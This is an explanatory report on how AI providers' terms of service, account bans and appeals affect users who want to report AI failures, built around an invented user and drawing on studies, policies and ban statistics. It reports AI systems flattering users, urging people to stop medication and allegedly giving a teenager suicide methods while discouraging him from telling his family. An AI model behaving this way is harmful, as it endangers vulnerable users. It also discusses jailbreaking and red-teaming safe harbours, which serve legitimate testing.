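# Account bans and the reporting of AI failures by users

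## How users meet AI failures, and what providers can do to their accounts

People use AI chatbots and agents through accounts controlled by the provider, the company that runs the service, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. To open an account, a user accepts the provider's terms of service, a contract that normally includes a usage policy, the provider's rules on what people may use the service for. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that breaking the usage policy therefore breaks the contract, and that the provider may respond by closing the account or going to court. The term "ban" covers both temporary closures (suspensions) and permanent ones (terminations).

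People who use AI services run into AI failures, meaning behaviour by an AI system that harms someone or plainly could, whatever its cause. Users generally need their accounts to show anyone else what happened, and the company whose system failed decides whether they keep them.

### What users see that tests miss

Providers test their systems before release, but testing misses some faults. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of systems for reporting AI flaws, states that developers cannot identify all the critical flaws in what they build, particularly when people use it in settings that nobody considered during development.

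On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained online. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that some users found the new version annoying or buggy, while others found that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and agreed with conspiracy theories. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model aimed to please by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and lists mental health among the concerns.

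Nobody had built a system to collect those complaints. Dai and colleagues argue that the complaints were noticed because the fault affected nearly everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. A fault that affected only a small group of users and did not suit a popular post could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers also caution that a single bad experience does not show that the system has a general problem, though many similar ones suggest that it might. Each missing report makes such a pattern a little harder to see, and if the failure is rare, a few missing reports may hide it.

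### Why the user often holds the only outside record

A chatbot's bad answer exists only as text in a conversation, and outsiders have no way to look it up. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues contrast chatbots with earlier technology: a search engine needs no account, and many social media posts are public, but the prominent AI models require an account and show their output only to the person who asked.

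If a tester types a user's question into a fresh account and gets a harmless answer, that answer is probably weak evidence of what the user saw. Chatbots increasingly adapt to each user, drawing on earlier conversations, stated preferences and guesses about who the person is. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that such a system has no single stable behaviour to test, yet the usual audit puts simulated prompts to a model with no memory of any user. This is a position paper and does not measure how many harms those audits miss.

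So the conversation itself is the main evidence. Normally the provider can access it on its own servers, and the user can access it through the account. After a ban, only the provider can, though the user keeps any screenshots or exported copies they have already made.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel. Someone must be able to detect the harm and recognise it as an AI failure. A record must be created, survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's scope. An event that fails at any stage is not counted. Bans affect the middle stages, where the record must survive and someone must be willing to pass it on.

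### An invented example

Nora, an invented user, has bipolar disorder and takes a medicine that her psychiatrist prescribed. For months she has talked about work, sleep and her illness to a chatbot that draws on their earlier conversations. One night, in distress, she writes that she has thought about hurting herself and asks whether the medicine is to blame. The chatbot replies that it probably is, and tells her to stop taking it at once without speaking to her doctor. She stops taking it, and ten days later she is in hospital.

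When she comes home, she wants to tell somebody about the chatbot's advice. She has one screenshot. Everything else is in her account, where the advice appears alongside her own statements about self-harm, a subject that the provider's usage policy restricts. OpenAI's help page about deactivated accounts lists "violence and self-harm" among common violations, but doesn't specify whether that includes a person describing her own distress.

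Some real cases are similar to Nora's. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, describes the death of a 16-year-old. ChatGPT allegedly gave him details of suicide methods and at times discouraged him from telling his family. The study also describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which ChatGPT gave detailed instructions on drug use and eating disorders to people posing as vulnerable adolescents. The death was followed by a lawsuit, and the campaign group had planned its test in advance, whereas Nora has no lawyer or research team.

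Many people are probably in roughly her position, though nobody knows how many. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to pick out 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms written over 18 months. The model assigned 5,393 of them to a category for severe mental health crises and help with self-harm. These figures are rough. In a sample the researchers checked, about three in ten of the posts the model had accepted as harm-related were not. Reddit's users are also younger, more male and more American than the general public.

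Nora would be reporting an adverse event, which is harm that follows the use of a product and is reported before anyone has shown that the product caused it. Her illness might have put her in hospital anyway, but her report would still be useful when counted with others. Dai and colleagues use the US system for vaccine side effects as one of their models. Officials in that system look for an event that occurs more often than its background rate, and then investigate.

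A flaw report, which is a structured account of a weakness in an AI system, requires more because it must give somebody else what they need to reproduce the weakness. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel recommend that it include the system involved, the times, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policies it violates and tags that help set priorities. For bad outputs, they also recommend measuring how often the output appears. Nora could describe what happened, but she may well not know which version of the model she was using, which developers told the *FLARE-AI* researchers they need. To measure the frequency, she would have to ask repeatedly about self-harm and her medicine, which would be dangerous for her and would look to the provider like someone trying to get forbidden answers.

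### Three ways a ban can suppress a report

Suppose that Nora loses her account. The reason for the ban determines what evidence would expose the problem and what would fix it.

**A ban for reporting.** Nora complains to the provider or posts her screenshot, and the provider closes her account because she did. This is retaliation, and proving it requires proving the provider's motive. The dates of the complaint and the ban help, and internal messages would help more. Across many users, one could compare how often people who complained lost their accounts with how often similar people who did not complain lost theirs. The natural remedy is a protected channel, a way to report failures that the provider may not hold against the user.

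Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues describe an artist who tested the image generator Midjourney and found what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation, so an outsider cannot tell whether it objected to the findings or to the prompts that produced them. Ordinary users have described milder treatment. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a few users of companion chatbots said that they had tried to report harm and were deflected, blamed or ignored. One got a "wall of legalese" from a moderator at the companion app Replika, who suggested that the user had probably tried to jailbreak the system, or trick it into breaking its safety rules.

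**A ban for the conversation being reported.** In this version, nobody at the provider objects to Nora's complaint. A filter or a reviewer flags her statements about self-harm, and the provider closes her account under its usage policy, perhaps while she is still in hospital. Her report could itself trigger the ban if she attaches the transcript and a reviewer checks it for violations. The provider's motive hardly matters here. The relevant questions are whether it applied its policy correctly, how often it misjudges people in distress, and whether anyone read the passage in context. A competent appeals process would help. A rule that material inside a report cannot count as a violation might also help, although someone who wanted forbidden material could then attach a complaint to it as cover.

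A post on OpenAI's user forum may describe such a case. In *Seeking Advice After ChatGPT Account Deactivation and Pending Privacy Request*, the user echoesofthought wrote that OpenAI had permanently deactivated their account, which held years of journals and reflections, some from periods of poor mental health, and had rejected an appeal. The user suspected a false positive or a misreading of context. The post gives only the user's side, is unverified, and does not identify the content that led to the ban.

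**An unrelated ban.** The provider closes Nora's account for a reason unrelated to her report or her conversation, and she loses the evidence along with the account. OpenAI's help page lists several such reasons, including sharing an account, signs of a break-in, and failure to complete an identity check. Some of these closures protect the user. *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a number of ChatGPT users complained of sudden bans in November 2026. One suspected that connecting through different countries had caused the ban. Another said that OpenAI had linked the account to one it had already closed, which the user denied owning. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) likewise treats the reports as unverified and adds that some people lost access to saved chats. A promise not to punish reporters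 would not help Nora here. She needs a copy of her conversation whether or not she gets the account back, so the useful evidence for this case is about what providers keep after a ban and whether they hand it over.

Even an account closure that the provider considers a mistake can have this effect. In *Account Deactivated*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user reported receiving a reply that the deactivation was an error and that access would return, but wrote that it never did. The login screen had shown the error code "account_deactivated", the same code that one of the Pro subscribers saw in November 2026. Nora could not tell from such a code which kind of ban she had received, and without a fuller explanation she could reasonably suspect the worst.

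That suspicion can matter even if no ban follows. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid permitted conduct because they fear a penalty. Nora might keep quiet because she expects to lose her account, or delete the conversation so that nobody can use it against her. Rowe and colleagues paraphrase a post by someone who had used a chatbot as a therapist, then deleted the chats and the account, and remained terrified that the company would flag them to the police or that the chats would leak. This person's fear was not of a ban, and one post can't show how common the reaction is, but it does show that users may delete the record of a conversation themselves.

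### Three kinds of reporter

Nora is an ordinary user, meaning she met a failure while using the service for her own purposes. Ordinary users rarely plan to collect evidence, and the person harmed may be in no state to report the failure, so relatives sometimes do it for them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which draws on 185 reports, used a separate questionnaire for second-hand reports that asked whether the respondent was a parent, sibling or partner. A relative may be unable to get into the user's account even before a ban. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds little work on how to support voluntary reporting, including by people with limited technical knowledge.

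Testers set out to find failures. Some work for the provider, some work under contract to it, and others are independent researchers with no contractual tie. The people who have written about bans are mostly independent researchers. Testers can save their outputs as they go, but they often have to break the usage policy deliberately, because they learn whether the system will produce forbidden output by asking for it. The case for tolerating this rests on good faith, which means acting to find or report a problem while taking care not to cause harm. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues start from a US Department of Justice definition of good faith, written for computer security research, and widen it to cover any unwanted behaviour of an AI system.

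A provider's employees may see internal test results and logs that users cannot. By reporting a failure, they risk losing their jobs and possibly being sued over confidentiality, so losing a chatbot account would matter little to them. Their protection is a matter for employment and whistleblower law, and evidence about their fears does not apply to Nora.

Using a model and testing it can overlap. During the GPT-4o episode, some people reported answers they had stumbled on. Dai and colleagues note that others deliberately prompted the model to give dangerous replies to show that it could be done. Nora would be testing the model herself if she repeated her question to check that the first answer was no accident.

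The usual proposal for protecting testers is a safe harbour, a promise or rule that they won't be punished for conduct that meets stated conditions. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask providers for a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account penalties. In return, researchers stay within the agreed scope, report flaws promptly and, where the policy requires it, keep the details confidential for a set period, usually 90 days. These terms are reasonable for someone planning an experiment, but Nora was asking for help and had no such rules to read beforehand.

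## What the terms of service forbid and permit

Nora accepted a contract when she opened her account, and several of its clauses affect what she can do about the chatbot's advice. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read the terms of six services clause by clause (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, and Le Chat from the French company Mistral AI). They used archived copies from 6 November 2025 of the terms shown to consumers in the European Union, and a checklist of 59 questions. Four annotators worked in six pairs, one pair to a service, and each pair compared its answers. In 57 cases only one of the two had recorded the information, and in another 29 they had recorded different information. An annotator with experience of legal terms then settled the answers with them. Since even researchers with a checklist recorded different answers, a user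 who skims the terms before a first conversation has little chance of knowing what they contain.

The study covers only documents that form part of the contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have also changed terms or policies since the study ended, so some findings need checking against the newer wording.

### Who answers for a harmful reply

All six services made users solely responsible for both inputs and outputs, and liable if a third party complained. None of the services accepted liability for outputs. Pandit and colleagues object that users cannot be responsible for outputs, because a reply depends on the model and on instructions that the provider adds to the user's words, while the user can only reword the question.

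The contracts vary more than that finding suggests. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply in the United States and most other countries, define "Content" as both inputs and outputs and make the user responsible for all of it. In Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the clause on the user's responsibility covers inputs and the actions Claude takes on the user's behalf, but not outputs. But the user agrees to cover Anthropic's losses from claims connected with using the outputs or with the user's own feedback. OpenAI asks only businesses for such an indemnity. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK, the company accepts responsibility for losses that were reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up.

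Holding users responsible makes sense for someone who has a model write a phishing email and then sends it, but much less for Nora, who stopped taking her medicine because of an output about her. OpenAI's US and European terms both forbid using output about a person for any purpose that could materially affect that person, and they give medical decisions as an example. OpenAI probably had employers, lenders and the like in mind, but the wording doesn't exclude a decision that a user makes about herself. If it covers Nora's decision, she can't truthfully describe how the advice harmed her without admitting that she broke the terms.

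Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a similar oddity. It classes a recommendation to stop a medicine as high-risk and requires users to have a qualified person review it before it reaches someone who might rely on it. A clinic that builds a service on Claude can arrange this, but a patient asking for herself at night has no one to review the answer.

Her messages about self-harm look safer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic's policy is similar, listing requests for methods as one example. On any ordinary reading, a woman who mentions having thought about hurting herself and asks whether a medicine is to blame is doing none of these things. OpenAI's policy is therefore more reassuring than its help page about deactivated accounts, though a filter or a hurried reviewer might not make the same distinction.

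### Checking whether it happens again

The terms limit how a user may try to reproduce a failure. OpenAI forbids bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", extracting output automatically and reverse engineering the models. *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (Bai, 2023) reports that OpenAI added the ban on circumvention in November 2023, in the same revision that created a right of appeal. Anthropic bans deliberately bypassing its guardrails without its prior permission, including by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026) are stricter. They forbid "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing", and the clause has no exception for testing with permission.

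Google and xAI have rules of this type too. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five companies' terms from November 2025 and found that all five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching guardrails or evading a ban. Pandit and colleagues found that every service except Google's explicitly banned jailbreaking. The two teams chose their documents differently, which may explain the disagreement. Davidson and colleagues also found Google's rules scattered and hard to match to a product, so a Gemini user may struggle to find out what testing is allowed.

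If Nora retyped her question by hand, she would bypass nothing and would probably be within OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. If she used a script to ask it 200 times and count the bad answers, she would break OpenAI's ban on automatic extraction and Anthropic's ban on automated access to consumer accounts. Mistral's phrase "similar testing" is vague enough that it might cover even retyping. The companies have a reason to be strict, since someone seeking forbidden instructions might run the same script.

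People can also break the terms when they are only trying to save the evidence. OpenAI forbids users to share their login or make their account available to anyone else, so Nora's brother would break the terms if he logged in to copy the conversation while she was in hospital. A banned user who opened a second account to recreate the conversation would violate Anthropic's policy. Mistral allows each person only one account, even without a ban.

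Anthropic's consumer terms contain a still broader prohibition, which bars users from using the service for conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to detriment of any kind, "including reputational harms". An embarrassing answer that spreads online causes such harm. The clause governs use of the service, so posting an answer that Claude gave unprompted probably doesn't violate it, while prompting Claude in order to publish the result comes closer to violating it. Anthropic also asks users to report harmful outputs, by email or with the thumbs-down button, so it probably did not write the clause to silence them, though a nervous user could still read it that way.

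### Anthropic's rule on cruelty toward its models

Anthropic's usage policy now also prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (Business Standard, October 2026) reported that the ban applies only in extreme cases, not to ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or research.

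Anthropic's policy itself contains no exception for research into how models respond to abuse, although its section on computer systems allows authorised security research and its section on surveillance allows journalism. The consumer terms define the whole agreement as those terms plus the documents they expressly incorporate, so an exception stated only in an announcement gives weaker protection than one in the policy.

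A tester who abuses Claude for hours to see whether it becomes manipulative would have to argue that the abuse was not "needless" because the test required it. Nora could send the chatbot a furious message after leaving hospital without much risk, since one outburst is not sustained abuse. It is harder to say whether the terms forbid a person from berating it for days during a manic episode, and that conversation might well contain a failure worth reporting.

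### When a report counts as misuse

OpenAI's European terms, unlike its US terms, forbid users from misusing its reporting or appeals processes, including by making "manifestly unfounded submissions". Any breach of the terms is a ground for closing an account, so OpenAI could in principle close a European user's account over a manifestly unfounded report or appeal against a ban.

Providers have good reasons to want a rule like this. Staff have to read the complaints, organised groups can file false ones to get other people's content removed, and a script can file thousands. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, also requires OpenAI to keep a form open for EU users to report illegal content. The phrase "manifestly unfounded" appears in that law as well. It requires online platforms to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints, and then to stop processing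 their complaints for a time.

The word "manifestly" should protect honest users, because it suggests a report that is obviously baseless, not just mistaken or unproven. But OpenAI decides what is manifest, its terms don't define the word, and they can apply to a single report. With only one screenshot, Nora could be sure of what happened and still doubt that OpenAI would agree. People with thin evidence have the most to fear from this rule, though their reports of adverse events are worth collecting. This argument is based on the rule's wording and doesn't show that anyone has kept quiet because of it.

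Mistral's EEA terms deal with the same problem with less risk to honest users. Only someone who repeatedly sends manifestly unfounded or abusive notifications faces a penalty, which is restricted use of the reporting tool. This seems the better rule, since it should stop most spam without penalizing a user who misjudges one report.

Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union* (2025) require users to promptly report any of their own inputs or outputs that they identify as violating the usage policy or as dangerous for minors. Users must also delete this content from their accounts wherever the product has a feature for that. Mistral may use a conversation reported as prohibited content to enforce its usage policy, and nothing in the terms exempts the reporter, so Mistral can use the conversation against the user who was required to report it.

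A user can copy the output before reporting a failure. OpenAI and Mistral both give the user ownership of the output, and nothing in their consumer terms forbids taking a screenshot. Anthropic also transfers its rights in the output, but only if the user has complied with the terms.

### Feedback as consent to training

The easiest way to report a bad answer is usually the thumbs-down button, and pressing it can reduce the user's privacy. Anthropic lets users opt out of having their conversations used to train its models, but if a user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the related conversation and will use it for training anyway. It makes the same exception for conversations it flags for safety review.

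Pandit and colleagues found this rule only in Anthropic's terms. Mistral has an equivalent rule in its terms of 28 November 2025 for consumers outside the EU and in its EEA terms of April 2026, though the EEA terms limit the use of feedback to what is "strictly necessary". OpenAI's US terms let it use feedback "without restriction" but do not specify how that fits with its opt-out.

These rules have a practical case behind them, because engineers need the conversation to see what went wrong, and training on bad answers is one way to prevent them. But a company could investigate a conversation without training on it, and it could ask for the two permissions separately. To report one reply with the button, Nora would have to send in her diagnosis, the name of her medicine and her thoughts of self-harm, and give up the training opt-out for all of it. She would have more control if she wrote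 to Anthropic's email address for harmful outputs, because she could describe the advice and leave out the rest, though her report would then be harder to check. If Anthropic's systems had already flagged the conversation for safety review, the opt-out no longer covered it, so she might give up less by using the button than it seems.

### Mistral's ban on reporting to authorities

The clauses so far concern reports to the provider. Pandit and colleagues also found a clause, only in Mistral's terms, that they read as forbidding customers to report a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law requires them to. The 28 November 2025 version of Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) supports that reading. Customers must tell Mistral about a serious incident within 48 hours of learning of it. They must not report it to a "Competent Authority", meaning a government body that enforces AI law,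 unless such a law requires it, and even then they must try to notify Mistral before they report.

Mistral explains the 48-hour duty in the same clause. It has to report serious incidents involving its general-purpose models with "systemic risks", a legal category in the EU's AI Act, and it can do so only if customers tell it what happened. This reason doesn't explain the ban, which covers every Mistral product. Perhaps Mistral wants to spare regulators duplicate or conflicting accounts. As a result of the ban, a regulator may never hear of an incident that Mistral decides it need not report.

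The researchers worried that the terms did not distinguish business customers from individual consumers. Later documents suggest that the ban was not aimed at consumers. Mistral's index of its terms, quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), lists the Additional Terms among the documents for commercial customers. The EEA consumer terms of April 2026 contain no such ban, and they define the entire agreement as those terms plus the usage policy. But the terms for consumers outside the EU require users to comply with any other terms posted on Mistral's legal site, which include the Additional Terms. That wording could be read to extend the ban to those consumers, though Mistral probably didn't intend it to.

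It is also unclear whether the ban still applies to businesses. ConductAtlas quotes the 48-hour duty, but not the ban, from a version dated 25 September 2026. Mistral's consumer terms have changed too, and ConductAtlas dates the newest version to 12 October 2026.

If Nora's chatbot belonged to a health app built on a Mistral model, the app company would be Mistral's customer. The November 2025 wording would have barred the company from voluntarily reporting her case to an AI regulator. Nora could have reported it herself because she was not the customer, if she knew such a regulator existed. This restriction would not have stopped either of them from telling a doctor, a journalist or a public incident database. Whether a court would enforce it is a separate question.

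### Closing the account

The providers keep wide discretion over closing accounts, and European users have somewhat more protection.

| | OpenAI, US terms | OpenAI, European terms | Anthropic, US terms | Mistral, EEA terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds | OpenAI determines that there is a breach, a legal duty or a risk of harm | The same, but OpenAI must act "reasonably and objectively" | Anthropic believes there is a breach, or has a legal duty; it can end a subscription for any reason | Breach, unpaid fees, legal duty or "actual risk or harm" |
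| Advance notice | Only for inactive accounts | Reasonable efforts, with exceptions | Only for inactive accounts | Where possible, with a chance to remedy the breach |
| Appeal | To OpenAI's support team | To OpenAI's support team | Through Anthropic's support centre | By email to Mistral |
| Disputes | Arbitration, with exceptions | The user's local courts | Courts in San Francisco | Courts where the user lives, or in Paris |

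A European user can use the words "reasonably and objectively" to challenge a ban. If OpenAI treated Nora's plea for help as promotion of self-harm, she could argue in a local court that no reasonable reader would. But the standard applies only to OpenAI's finding that a user broke the rules, not to its choice of penalty, so it does little to help a European user whose breach is real but trivial.

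None of the six services that Pandit and colleagues studied specified which breaches lead to suspension and which to termination. Anthropic's current policy lists a warning, slower or limited access, suspension and termination, but doesn't tie any of them to particular conduct. Without a published list of penalties for each breach, Nora cannot tell whether a misjudged message would bring a warning or make her lose years of conversations. Such a list might help people who want to misbehave just below the threshold, though, and context does matter in cases like hers.

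ConductAtlas quotes a Google rule under which users who severely or repeatedly violate the generative AI policies can lose their whole Google Account, which for many people includes their email. Anthropic reserves the right to pass users' inputs and outputs to law enforcement at its sole discretion, and Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* also mentions reports to the authorities. The Reddit user who feared that a company would flag old therapy chats to the police was therefore worried about a power that at least one provider claims.

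Advance notice of a ban matters mainly because it gives users time to save evidence. Under its European terms, OpenAI gives notice so that users can export their conversations, but it can skip the notice if it considers it inappropriate or believes that continued access would cause damage. Anthropic may delete a user's data once it ends access, and Mistral warns that users may be unable to export anything afterwards.

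If the appeal fails, a US user of ChatGPT generally has to take the dispute to a private arbitrator. The user must first send OpenAI a notice and allow 60 days to settle informally. Small-claims cases are exempt, and users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening the account or of a change to the arbitration terms. Nora had used her account for months before the bad advice, so she could no longer opt out unless those terms had just changed. According to ConductAtlas, Mistral's consumer terms also require arbitration, presumably only outside Europe, since the EEA version lets users sue in their home country.

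OpenAI's US terms rule out class actions as well. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service groups them into batches of up to 50, but each person can win only individual relief. OpenAI also caps damages, as far as the law allows, at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, so a lawyer has little reason to take a single case. These limits matter most if the ban was retaliation, which is hard to prove from one user's case.

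## How accounts are banned and how appeals work

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a partial account of how they enforce the rules that Nora agreed to. Both companies describe the early steps fairly clearly but are vaguer about the later ones, which matter most to someone banned by mistake.

### From a flag to a decision

AI companies monitor users mostly with software. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. OpenAI also acts on complaints from other people. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a similar system, in which several classifiers run during a conversation and each checks for one type of harm. These classifiers are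 versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

The chatbot's own reply can trigger a flag. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* says that the company's systems may detect "prompts or outputs" that conflict with its guidelines. If the advice that Nora stop taking her medicine broke those guidelines, the failure she wants to report could count against her account. The article doesn't explain how OpenAI distinguishes between users who tried to get a harmful reply and users who got one without asking for it.

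It is unclear whether a person then looks at the flag. OpenAI writes that its team "may review flagged content". OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* adds that human oversight supplements the company's automated systems, but doesn't specify at which stage. Anthropic's EU report mentions people who review Claude's answers during training, but doesn't mention anyone who reviews bans. None of these documents gives the share of bans that a person approves beforehand.

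### Why accurate software can still ban many innocent people

A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still flag more innocent users than rule-breakers, because innocent users vastly outnumber rule-breakers. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, break the rules. Its software correctly flags 90% of these, or 90,000 accounts. It wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other 99.9 million, but that is 99,900 accounts. If the provider bans every flagged account, about 53% of its bans are wrong.

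Human review helps a great deal if the reviewers are good:

| Illustrative policy | Violators banned | Innocent users banned | Share of bans that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban every flagged account | 90,000 | 99,900 | 53% |
| Reviewers clear 90% of the innocent users and 10% of the violators | 81,000 | 9,990 | 11% |
| Reviewers clear 50% of the innocent users and 10% of the violators | 81,000 | 49,950 | 38% |

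The last row shows what might happen if reviewers trust the software too much, or see only the flagged sentence and not the conversation around it. Review has other drawbacks too. At five minutes a case, 189,900 flags would take nearly 16,000 hours, or about nine people working full time for a year. Some violators would keep their accounts. Strangers would also read the private conversations of 99,900 people who had done nothing wrong, which Nora might mind almost as much as a ban.

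The result depends heavily on how common violations are. If 1% of accounts broke the rules instead of 0.1%, the same software would produce 900,000 correct flags and 99,000 wrong ones, so only about 10% of flags would be wrong. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents described here give neither the share of accounts that break the rules nor the error rates of their classifiers, so nobody can calculate the real share of wrong flags from them.

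Wrong flags probably aren't spread evenly among innocent users either. A self-harm classifier is unlikely to flag someone who asks only for recipes. If a million of the innocent users in the example discussed self-harm and received half of the wrong flags, each would have a one in twenty chance of being flagged, about a hundred times the risk for the other innocent users. Bad answers can also do the most damage in conversations about self-harm, so wrongful bans may well destroy a disproportionate amount of useful evidence.

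### Warnings and notices

OpenAI calls a warning "a notice, not an immediate suspension", but further violations can lead to a permanent ban. A ban can also come without a warning, because OpenAI warns users only about certain violations. When deciding on a penalty, the company considers how serious the violation is, what the law requires and whether the user has broken the rules before. A mistaken warning could therefore make a later penalty harsher, so it is worth appealing through the link in the warning email.

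Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that the company warns users when it believes their prompts violate its usage policy, and gives an email address for disputing a warning. For customers who connect their own software to Claude through its API, Anthropic bases warnings on the amount of violating activity across the whole account. The page lists three reasons for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of the terms of service.

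OpenAI says it "may notify" a banned user with details and reasons, but it does not commit to doing so. OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account because it has been deleted* tells people who see this message at login to look for an email, including in their spam folder. The same message appears whether OpenAI closed the account or the user deleted it. One user in the forum thread *Account Deactivated* described an email in which OpenAI wrote that it had detected activity its policies did not permit and had ended access immediately. The user denied knowingly breaking any rule, but an explanation that general gives an innocent person almost nothing to respond to.

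### Making an appeal

A user banned by OpenAI can appeal through the link in the emailed notice, or through an online form if they can't access that email. Someone who received no email has to contact support by chat. OpenAI asks for the user and organisation identifiers, any relevant context and, if the user suspects a break-in, dates and details of unrecognised charges. Nora could explain that she was asking for help, but if she wasn't given a reason for the ban, she might have to guess that her messages about self-harm were the problem.

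To appeal a ban, Anthropic's users must log in and complete a form. The Safeguards team, which also designs the systems that detect violations, then reviews the case. This is convenient because the team knows how its classifiers work, but the review is not independent. In late November 2026, Anthropic warned that replies were taking longer than normal. Neither company promises to answer by a particular date. European law gives some users further rights of appeal.

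Several OpenAI users allege that no person read their appeals. VPNLab's *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026) describes a customer of about four years who said OpenAI rejected one appeal within minutes and a more detailed one in about a minute. In the forum post *Account Deactivated by Glitched Fraud System Post-Incident*, a developer complained that "AI-assisted support" rejected an appeal without explanation. OpenAI hasn't confirmed either story. A person would be unlikely to read a detailed appeal carefully in a minute, though someone could have reviewed the account earlier.

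Another banned user in *Account Deactivated* received a reply stating that "the appropriate team" had reviewed the account and that the decision stood. The reply gave no further information, so even if a person did review the case, the user could not tell what the reviewer had looked at.

### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of bans, appeals and reversals. It reported 1.1 million bans for July to December 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). In August 2025 it reported 690,000 for January to June 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and it later reported 1.45 million for July to December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). In July 2026 it reported 11.4 million bans in six months, almost eight times the previous figure (Anthropic, 2026).

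| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Bans appealed | Appeals won | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

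The percentages are approximate because they are calculated from Anthropic's rounded counts and because Anthropic may decide an appeal in a later period than the ban.

The very low figures in the last column may understate the rate of wrongful bans, because bans that nobody appealed can also be wrong. Some people don't appeal because they know they broke the rules, and someone running thousands of fake accounts will probably open new ones instead of arguing about the old ones. Others never see the notice, think an appeal is hopeless or, like Nora, are in hospital.

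The share of appeals won isn't the error rate either, because it covers only the people who appealed, and wrongly banned users presumably have more reason to appeal than spammers do. Reviewers may also reject a good appeal, or restore the account of someone who broke a rule but deserves a second chance.

Crude estimates of how many accounts Anthropic wrongly banned in the first half of 2026 range from 42,000 to about 1.2 million. The lower figure assumes that only users who won their appeals were wrongly banned. The higher one assumes that users who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because many banned accounts may belong to spammers, but both figures assume that Anthropic decided every appeal correctly.

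A provider can have a low reversal rate even when most of its bans are wrong. Suppose the illustrative provider bans everyone its software flags. A tenth of the wrongly banned users appeal, none of the violators do, and reviewers accept half of the appeals. The provider would then report 189,900 bans and 4,995 reversals, a reversal rate of 2.6%, although 53% of the bans were wrong.

The change in 2026 is harder to interpret. Reversals rose about 25-fold while bans rose about eightfold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become more willing to correct them, or started banning different kinds of accounts. Its published totals don't separate bans by reason, so readers can't tell how many people were banned over conversations about self-harm rather than for spamming or being in an unsupported country. The two 2025 reports mention only violations of the usage policy, while the 2026 reports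 also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. Anthropic may have begun counting more kinds of bans, which could explain part of the increase.

The next figures may be higher still. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded its systems for finding and restricting violators in August and September 2026. In a filing for its share offering, the company estimated that customers who broke its rules had provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Bans therefore cost Anthropic money, which gives it a commercial reason to avoid careless ones, and a stronger reason when the account belongs to a large business customer than when it is free. The company also warned that some users could return through replacement accounts, so one person may appear in the ban count several times.

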